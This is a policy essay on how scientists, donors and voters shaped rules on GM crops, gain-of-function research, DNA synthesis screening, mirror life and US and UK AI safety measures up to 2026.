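Many scientists regard votes against GM crops as the product of scaremongering, and the evidence on safety mostly supports them. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale posed a greater risk to human health than conventional ones. PBS's *GMO foods pose greater risk to agriculture than human health, experts say* reports that the study also identified a serious farming problem, the spread of weeds and insects that resist the chemicals used with GM crops or produced by them.

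Many Swiss voters also misunderstood what they were voting on. Hirter and Linder (2005), in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005*, used a survey of 1,015 citizens, about 600 of whom had voted. Of these voters, 68% thought the initiative would ban genetic engineering in general, and only 31% mentioned that it concerned farming. Menzi reports that 13% of No voters told interviewers they had meant to vote against genetic engineering. Some Swiss had similarly confused Yes and No when voting on nuclear power in 1979. If 13% of all No voters in 2005 made this mistake, the true majority for the moratorium was about 61%.

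But the same survey makes it difficult to blame the campaign. Just over half of voters had made up their minds at least six weeks before the vote, and they were nearly ten points more likely to vote Yes than those who decided later. The campaign therefore reduced support for the moratorium, as campaigns reduced support for labels in California and Washington. Activists could have frightened people over a longer period, but then education should have offered some protection, and it had no measurable effect on the vote. Attitudes to the economy had the largest effect. Among people who favoured state intervention, 70% voted Yes, compared with 43% of those who preferred free competition. Support was 81% among voters furthest to the left and fell steadily towards the right.

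Three quarters of Yes voters gave opposition to genetic engineering as their main reason, but many wanted to wait for more research rather than reject it permanently. About a third saw no use for it in farming because they considered conventional varieties tastier and healthier. NRP 59 later reached a similar conclusion about the economic benefits, but not about health.

Swiss voters rejected restrictions on medicine in 1998 and approved restrictions on crops in 2005. The five-year limit, the farmers' support and the quieter opposition may explain the change better than a careful distinction between medicine and food, because 68% of voters in 2005 did not know they were voting only about crops.

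American research suggests that values and poor information often go together. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin found in 2016 that 64% of Americans in their survey opposed GM food, and that most of these opponents said they would oppose it whatever the risks and benefits. Safety studies will not shift that moral conviction. Yet Philip Fernbach and colleagues found in 2019 that the strongest opponents knew the least about genetics while thinking they knew the most.

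Giving people a choice about GM food may ease their concerns more than telling them they are wrong. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country before and after Vermont's labels appeared in shops. Opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to elsewhere. Food companies had feared the opposite and spent tens of millions of dollars to keep labels off their products.

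## Risky virus research and the screening of DNA orders

Few voters encounter a laboratory that alters dangerous viruses or a company that sells synthetic DNA, and for years experts and officials made American policy on both with hardly any public attention. Covid-19 drew public attention to virus research. The sale of DNA is still a subject for specialists, although two presidents and members of both parties in Congress have taken an interest in it.

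### The bird flu papers

Gain-of-function research is a loose term for experiments that give a microbe a new or stronger ability. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the controversial kind makes infectious agents better at causing disease, spreading or infecting new species. Its supporters say it helps scientists predict how viruses will evolve and design vaccines in advance. Critics fear that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic.

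The dispute began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. The NIH had funded both. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the American government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

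In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments to allow time for discussion. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the pause lasted a year, until January 2013. Scientists both started and ended it, as they had at Asilomar. Meanwhile, the advisory board read revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, and both journals published in full. The government also issued its first policy telling agencies to check the research they funded for results that somebody could misuse.

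### The Cambridge Working Group and its opponents

Three accidents at federal laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, another CDC laboratory sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. On 14 July, scientists and public health experts calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their statement called for researchers to curtail the creation of new potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks, the benefits and any safer alternatives. More than 300 people eventually signed it. The group was an informal network, mostly of academics on university salaries, and Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard,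 was one of the organisers.

A rival network, Scientists for Science, replied within weeks that researchers could do this work safely under existing rules and needed it to understand infectious disease. Fouchier and Kawaoka supported the network.

The two sides disagreed widely about the chance of an accident. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, of what is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, used the accident records of high-security laboratories in general. They estimated that each year of work in one laboratory on a virulent, transmissible flu virus carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Multiplying that by the possible death toll, they got an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier objected that the general record was a poor guide to his own laboratory, which had extra barriers and vaccinated its staff. He calculated that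 an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. Nobody could test either estimate directly, and a risk as small as Fouchier's is plausible only if every safeguard works and nobody has overlooked a way for it to fail. But the upper end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range also depends on pessimistic guesses about how far an engineered virus would spread.

On 17 October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The NIH told 21 projects to stop and later exempted ten of them. It is hard to say how much the scientists' campaign contributed, because the administration cited the summer's accidents, which would have put pressure on officials even without the Cambridge statement. But the campaign had already called for a pause and an assessment, and the government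 did both.

The pause ended with a review system instead of a ban. The White House published guidance in January 2017, in Obama's last days in office, and Trump's health department adopted it that December and lifted the pause, so the policy continued under presidents of both parties. A government committee would examine any proposal likely to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. It worked in private and reviewed only a handful of proposals over the next few years.

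### Covid-19 and the 2024 election

The advisory board started discussing further reforms in January 2020 but put them aside because of the pandemic, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2023). Experts were therefore considering tighter rules before most Americans had heard of the new coronavirus.

The pandemic drew politicians into the debate over this research. Some people believed that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, where scientists had altered bat coronaviruses partly with American money. Many virologists thought it had passed to people from animals sold at a market. In 2021 the Republican senator Rand Paul repeatedly accused Anthony Fauci, whose institute had provided the money, of funding gain-of-function research and lying about it. Fauci denied both. In 2023 Florida, under a Republican government, became the first state to ban research that enhances potential pandemic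 pathogens.

Voters were less divided than politicians. In a YouGov poll in March 2023, about two thirds of Americans thought the virus had probably or definitely come from a Chinese laboratory, including more than eight in ten Republicans and about half of Democrats. Democrats in power also tightened the rules. In December 2022 a Congress they controlled restricted funding for risky pathogen research in hostile countries, and in May 2024 the Biden administration extended special reviews to more experiments. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the new policy to Covid-19 and concern about Wuhan, and notes that it was narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists. Lipsitch gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), though he regretted that the public would learn so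 little about individual projects.

Biden's policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump directed officials by executive order to replace it and to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime.

The 2024 election clearly mattered here, but few people can have voted on the subject, because the economy and immigration dominated the campaign. According to the *Joint Statement* from the federal health department (HHS), the resulting policy fulfils a commitment by the president. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director traces it to a pledge he made to the American public at his confirmation hearing, four months after the election. Under a Democratic president the 2024 review system would probably have gone ahead, so the election decided whether the government would review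 this research or refuse to fund it. Covid-19 had already made some tightening likely under either party.

### What has happened since the order

The NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Scientists complained that tuberculosis is treatable and spreads slowly, which makes it an odd priority for a policy about pandemics.

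The replacement policy appeared in July 2026, almost 11 months late. U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) differs from the old system in several ways:

- It bans federal funding for seven kinds of result, such as making an agent more transmissible, if the research could also have serious consequences for society. Earlier policies required a review.
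- It covers any biological agent, where earlier policies relied on lists or on the potential to cause a pandemic.
- A single independent body will review borderline proposals from all agencies, normally within 90 days.
- Breaking the rules can cost a scientist or a whole university its federal life science funding for up to five years.

Each institution must also set up a review committee of at least five experts. The government encourages institutions to include local residents but doesn't require it, so the policy requires less public involvement than Cambridge's city council did in 1977.

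Much depends on who decides what counts as a serious consequence. Lipsitch, who had cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could apply the new policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology, which also opposed the recombinant DNA bills of 1977, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. The earlier suspension remains in force until the review body is working and agencies have published their own guidance, which is due in mid-November 2026.

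The policy cannot stop privately funded research, and the government acknowledges that doing so would take an Act of Congress. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The next president could also replace the policy as easily as Trump replaced Biden's, because it is an executive policy. Since 2012 American scientists have worked under five federal policies on this subject and one long funding pause, so each rule has been unusually short-lived compared with the referendum results and budget riders in earlier cases. The NIH also proposes, in its *Request for Comment* (2026), to replace its 50-year-old recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards.

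### How companies check DNA orders

Researchers buy made-to-order DNA online much as they buy chemicals. Companies that sell it can screen orders in the following way:

1. Software compares the requested sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a match, an expert at the company decides whether the match is a real concern.
3. The company verifies who the customer is and, for a worrying sequence, whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.
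4. The company fills the order or refuses it, keeps a record, and reports suspicious requests to the authorities.

Screening DNA orders appeals to policymakers because it applies at the point where a computer design becomes physical material. It is much less divisive than limits on research because it lets scientists keep doing most of what they already do.

Screening costs money, mainly to pay the experts who review orders. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that the price of DNA has fallen steadily while expert review has not become cheaper, so screening takes a growing share of each sale. A company that skips screening can undercut its rivals, which gives responsible companies a commercial reason to want a law that requires every company to screen.

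Screening is also imperfect. In 2024 researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that 36 of 38 companies had filled test orders that should have raised concern. An industry consortium called the test misleading because the companies knew the orders came from well-known MIT laboratories. This is a fair defense of the companies' checks on customers, but a weaker defense of their checks on DNA sequences.

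### From voluntary practice to a federal condition

Companies began screening orders on their own in the early 2000s, after scientists had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA and someone had posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, and many companies realized that a scandal could damage the whole industry. That year the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended common standards and suggested requiring federally funded scientists to buy from companies that met them. Officials preferred voluntary guidelines, which they could update more easily than a law. The leading companies agreed on a shared protocol in 2009, and the health department published voluntary guidance in 2010.

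Non-profit groups then kept the idea of a requirement under discussion. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a research institute funded mainly by grants, reported that most companies were following the guidance and that a rule for federal grantees would lead others to do so. In 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation co-founded by the media owner Ted Turner and funded by donors and foundations, joined the World Economic Forum in calling for a common international screening tool. NTI's work led to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which opened in 2024 with philanthropic money. Its free screening software weakened the objection that small companies could not afford to comply.

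President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 turned the recommendation into policy by telling agencies to fund research only if scientists bought DNA from companies that screened orders. Officials linked DNA screening to AI because they feared that AI would help people with little training design or make a biological weapon. The White House published the detailed framework in 2024, with the first requirements due to start on 26 April 2025.

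The timing fits the groups' account of their influence but doesn't prove that they caused the change. The central idea was already 17 years old and came from a government advisory board. Members of Congress from both parties had introduced screening bills in July 2023, three months before the AI order, and companies wanted standards too. In *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the developers of the common tool welcomed the order as a strong incentive for screening. The groups most plausibly made the proposal practical and kept raising it with officials until alarm about AI gave officials a reason to act. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, give a similar explanation, based on the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when a recognised problem, a worked-out solution and favourable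 politics coincide. They count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018, and 18 since 2022.

Voters have played almost no part in this history. The closest thing to a public fight was over a 2021 Maryland bill that would have fined uncertified DNA companies up to $1,000 a day. Its sponsors withdrew it after a technology trade association opposed it and warned of a patchwork of state laws, the same argument food companies had used against Vermont.

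### Rules and bills in late 2026

In May 2025, Trump issued an order cancelling Biden's framework, nine days after its first requirements were due to start. He asked officials for a stronger one within 90 days, but they took 18 months. Epstein and colleagues found that some scientists no longer knew which rules applied to them.

The replacement, published on 5 November 2026, is stricter in most respects. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening tools, whereas the 2024 framework let companies vouch for themselves. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Drew Endy, the Stanford bioengineer who helped organise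 the 2025 Asilomar meeting, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do the work in time.

| Place | Measure | Who would have to comply | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy | Scientists and institutions with federal life science funding | In full force from October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | Every company selling synthetic DNA in the country | Not passed |
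| European Union | Biotech Act | Every company making or selling it in the EU | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private companies | Stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published in 2024 |

Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsor the Senate bill, and the House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Large American DNA companies have endorsed a law covering the whole market. In June 2026 technology leaders warned Congress that AI was making biological weapons easier to create (Williams 2026, *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI wants the next Congress to merge and pass them.

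Companies, security experts and both parties favour the bills, so the main obstacle seems to be a lack of urgency. Members could delay the bills without losing votes, even though few would lose any by supporting them. The industry's support may also be self-interested. Mehta and Hopkins, who favour a law, warn that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than new competitors.

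An American law would affect foreign suppliers that want American customers, who make up 30–40% of the market. Only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic grant-maker, wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

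### The warning about mirror life

Mirror life, another biological risk, reached the agenda even faster. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published an article in *Science* about these hypothetical organisms, which were discussed at Asilomar two months later. They argued that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread without natural limits. A technical report of about 300 pages set out the evidence. The scientists thought nobody could make such an organism for at least ten years, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

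Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells but gave up that goal, which made the warning more credible. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supported the effort.

Nineteen months later, in a footnote to the July 2026 policy, the American government banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Almost no voter could have asked for the ban, and the scientists' article is by far the most likely reason for it. No government has passed a law against the research, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature, according to 虎嗅网.

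The footnote has probably not stopped any experiment so far. The few laboratories working toward mirror bacteria had mostly changed course already, and the bacteria were years away. But Collingridge's dilemma is mildest in such a case, because no company, job or medicine depends on mirror bacteria and little is lost by giving them up. The scientists also did not try to restrict most of the useful research, since individual mirror molecules may make good drugs and cannot reproduce.

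### Carrick Flynn's campaign in Oregon

In 2022 Carrick Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon's new sixth district, with preventing pandemics as his main cause. He had worked on AI policy and catastrophic risks at research centres in Oxford and Washington. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers, and many of its members donated to his campaign or volunteered for it.

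Most of the money came from one of them, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He funded Protect Our Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. It spent more than $10 million on Flynn, an extraordinary amount for a House primary. House Majority PAC, which normally helps Democrats against Republicans, added about $1 million, which infuriated the other Democratic candidates.

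Flynn lost the primary on 17 May, coming second of nine candidates with about 18% of the vote. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 37%. Protect Our Future had spent roughly $800 for each vote Flynn received.

Commentators and Flynn's own supporters offered several explanations for his loss. The advertisements ran so often that they annoyed people, and they made a billionaire's money the main story of the race. Reporters and rivals suspected that Bankman-Fried wanted an ally in Congress on cryptocurrency, though Flynn said that the two had never met and that he had no special interest in the subject. Flynn had grown up in Oregon but had spent years away and seldom voted there. Salinas had a record in the legislature, union support and over $1 million in help from the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus.

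His weak local ties probably hurt him more than the source of the money. That spring, the same super PAC supported Jasmine Crockett in Texas, Valerie Foushee in North Carolina and Lucy McBath in Georgia, who were already elected politicians, and all three won. The comparison is rough, because the PAC spent far less on each of them and attracted less hostile coverage. Its money did help him, an unknown candidate, finish second.

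The result is weak evidence of whether Oregonians cared about pandemics. No candidate opposed preventing them, many of the advertisements focused on Flynn's life story, and Democrats had many other reasons to prefer Salinas. Even a win would have given the cause only one of 435 votes in the House. Bankman-Fried's political spending ended when FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

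In April 2025 Salinas and Rich McCormick, a Republican, introduced a bill to have NIST develop standards for screening DNA orders. Biosecurity groups thus gained a sponsor in Salinas, whom Flynn's supporters had spent more than $10 million trying to defeat.

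## Philanthropy, expert advisers and executive action on AI

Carrick Flynn's campaign was an expensive attempt to gain one sympathetic vote in Congress. Donors who shared his concerns could influence government for less money by paying for experts whom officials wanted to hire anyway. From 2022, such experts worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and some of them helped with the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies' use of their existing powers. It does not need a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it on his first day in office, as Trump did with this one.

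### Grants and fellowships

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that also supported the warning about mirror life and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The amounts are fairly well documented, partly because the donors publish their grants and partly because critics have looked for them. One source is *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, a record from Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Other figures come from two articles in the Washington Examiner, a conservative magazine: *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) and *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The figure for RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, comes from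 a hostile 2024 letter by Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee.

| Recipient | Amount | What it paid for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $97 million, 2019–2021 | Almost the whole budget of a new think tank | Washington Examiner |
| Technology Policy Fellowship | $2.87 million, January 2022 | Training and full-time placements in AI or biosecurity policy | Good Ventures |
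| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $11.8 million, 2023 | Support for a group that places fellows in government | Washington Examiner |
| RAND | $16 million, 2023 | Research on potential risks from advanced AI | Senate Commerce Committee |

Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them find one- or two-year placements, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profit organisations pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the executive branch. The host office gets an expert at little or no cost and decides what the fellow works on. By the Washington Examiner's count, Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the defence and commerce departments.

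Much less is known about what the fellows changed. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who supported export controls on advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for those chips. His office did not answer when the magazine asked whether the fellow helped write it, and a senator who worries about China could easily have had the idea himself.

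The fellowships may matter more in the long run for the careers they start. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, so it has an interest in the figure being high. But both fellows Horizon profiled for their work on export controls received offers to stay in government.

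Senior officials also moved between these institutions. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on chip exports to China. Georgetown continued to pay his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so no donor was paying for his White House work. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The magazine concedes that his ties to CSET don't show that CSET's donors dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

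### The letters of March and May 2023

Two open letters brought the dangers of advanced AI to a much larger audience. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute's largest donor was Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so this campaign did not depend on Moskovitz's money. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, whose donors included Open Philanthropy, published a one-sentence statement saying that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of researchers.

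No leading AI laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company in July 2023. The biologists who asked for a moratorium in 1974 got one, partly because many of them would have done the experiments themselves and most of their colleagues depended on the same federal funder. By contrast, most of the 2023 signatories worked outside the companies they wanted to pause, and those companies were competing for customers.

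The letters' effect on governments is harder to judge. Ministers and officials mentioned them, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded publicly to the May statement. But Sunak had met the three chief executives six days before it appeared, and the White House had called in AI executives at the start of the month. The release of ChatGPT the previous November had already given politicians a reason to pay attention. The letters probably helped make extinction a respectable subject for politicians, because they could now cite the people building the technology.

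### RAND and the order of October 2023

Biden's order covered discrimination, privacy, workers and much else. Its most disputed part, section 4, required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No model known at the time had used that many. Officials based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

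Matheny, by then running RAND, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed a major White House action due the following week. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for section 4 of the executive order. A RAND spokesman described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes him defending the sharing of research as part of RAND's purpose.

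Cruz adds in his letter that the order adopted all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the official testified on 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed the very long order, and the White House must have had much of the text already. Other groups were also giving similar advice. In July, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank funded by foundations, companies and governments, had sent the White House proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time (CNAS (2023)). That same month, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release.

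RAND therefore very likely shaped the wording of section 4. Nobody has shown that the order would have lacked such a section without RAND, or that Open Philanthropy told RAND what to recommend.

### Britain's taskforce

Britain used public money from the start. Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April 2023. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chairman. He had just published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". The taskforce recruited researchers from universities and AI companies to test new models for dangerous abilities. In November, Sunak announced at an international summit at Bletchley Park that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute.

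Critics linked Sunak's interest in catastrophic risks to advisers and researchers with connections to effective altruism. Some of those connections were real, and Hogarth's views were public when ministers chose him. It is less certain that the advisers changed Sunak's mind. He also wanted Britain to have an international role after leaving the European Union, and a summit on AI safety was an easy way to get one.

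Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute that the previous government had created, but ministers did not introduce the binding rules they had promised. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute, directed it more towards crime and national security, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Parliament never passed an act to establish it, so it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on companies' agreement to test models before release.

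### Politico's criticism and the replies

In October 2023 Politico described Open Philanthropy's fellows as part of a billionaire's influence network. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings in *Fortune*. More than a dozen AI fellows were working in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's work on AI with three other senators, each of whom had a fellow in his office. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that the government license AI developers, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

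Critics told Politico that the network was steering Congress towards distant dangers and away from existing harms, such as discrimination by automated systems. Rules on those harms would also have constrained technology companies sooner. The 2023 order is weak evidence for this charge, since it covered discrimination and workers at length as well as dangerous models. But the critics could still be right about Congress. A senator's office has time for only a few technology bills, and choosing which ones to draft shapes the agenda without a recorded vote.

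They also suspected that the network favoured large companies. Licences and compulsory tests cost a rich company little and could keep smaller rivals out. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given early support to OpenAI. While running RAND, Matheny was also one of five trustees of a body that oversees Anthropic. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

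These conflicts of interest were real, but large companies did not all want the same thing. By 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a campaign against strict rules for advanced models, with support from Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Anthropic supported limits on chip exports that cost Nvidia sales. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had earlier said that advanced AI frightened him, but he now wanted someone to identify a specific threat before he would legislate. Open Philanthropy's network had not captured Congress, which passed no law of the kind the network was said to want.

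Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and does not select fellows for their opinions. A person close to the organisation told the Washington Examiner that some fellows doubt the case for export controls, and a few have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group funded by donations, still objects to fellows working on any policy in which their funders have an interest, whatever the fellows believe.

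Defenders of the fellowships also point to industry's far larger spending. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, and Meta alone spent about $26 million in 2025. Politico itself reported in December 2023 that technology companies were helping to pay for other AI fellows in Congress through a scientific society. In August 2025, a super PAC network backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz launched with $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). That was slightly more than CSET had received from Open Philanthropy in three years.

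Corporate lobbying and Open Philanthropy's grants are hard to compare directly, because companies lobby on taxes, competition and immigration as well as AI, while the grants were concentrated on a few subjects. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET averaged about $32 million a year, nearly half of what the five companies spent on lobbying in 2022, but lobbying totals leave out what companies spend on research and advertising. Industry clearly has more money overall. Still, in 2022 and 2023 philanthropy had unusual influence for the modest amount it spent, because hardly anyone else was offering Congress full-time staff who understood AI.

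### Does outreach change what legislators do?

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether an AI think tank could get legislators' attention. In late 2021 they emailed about 7,300 American state legislative offices and randomly varied the message. One version offered expert information with a fact sheet. Another told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The comparison group received only background on the think tank. Each version emphasised either the ethics of AI or competition over the technology, making six different emails.

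The researchers measured engagement by clicks and by registration for and attendance at a webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the comparison group and stories raised it by 34%, too small a difference to show that stories work better. Emphasising ethics was as effective as emphasising competition. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more responsive, which fits the idea that outsiders have most influence while a subject is new. Well-staffed legislatures also responded more, though Schiff and Schiff point out that those with the fewest staff may need the help most.

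*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) measured legislators' public support for bills and programmes, which takes much more commitment than clicking on a link. It reports four experiments, run in two states between 2016 and 2018, in which three lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators technical information about real bills and budget items. None of the experiments found that the information made legislators more likely to sponsor a bill or tweet in support of a programme. In one of them, no legislator in either group sent the tweet.

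The most useful of the four concerned bills to help military veterans. Legislators received the same briefing from either a disabled veteran who campaigned on the issue or a member of the legislature's staff. The campaigner met 22 of his 24 legislators but did not raise support for the bills. The staff member raised support by about four percentage points, close to the five points found in an earlier experiment with the same person. Camp and colleagues think legislators discount information from people with a cause to promote.

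If that is right, it helps to explain why donors get more from fellowships than from conventional lobbying. A fellow works inside the office with the standing of staff, although an outside group pays the salary. The evidence is indirect, since the experiment involved one staff member and a subject far from AI. A legislator who knows who pays the fellow may also discount the fellow's advice in the same way.

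### What survived the 2024 election

The executive order's main weakness was that a new president could overturn it. RAND researchers warned of this in an April 2024 paper on AI and false information, and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. That summer, the Republicans promised to repeal the order. AI was a minor issue in the campaign, and probably few people voted for Trump because of this pledge. He still revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*), which ended the duty to report safety tests.

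The body that tested AI models survived the change of administration. The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to do much of the order's technical work, and in 2024 it added a consortium of about 200 companies, universities and other organisations (Scott Nover, GZERO Media). The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but it still tested models from companies that volunteered, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed agreements in 2024. The order's policy on DNA screening also returned in a stricter form after an 18-month gap.

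The measures that lasted were mostly those that companies and officials found useful whichever party was in power. Companies got free testing by government specialists, and officials learned what the models could do. A compulsory report offered companies nothing, so they had no reason to defend it. The centre has survived, but its independence has proved more fragile. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at the centre, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

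### The order of June 2026

The administration left AI companies largely alone until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Officials then drafted an order under which the government would examine such models before release. Trump was due to sign it in May in front of technology executives. According to the legal website Lawfare, the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The main public objection was that reviews would slow American companies in their race with China. On 2 June, twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version that cut the government's early access to the models from 90 days to 30.

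The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
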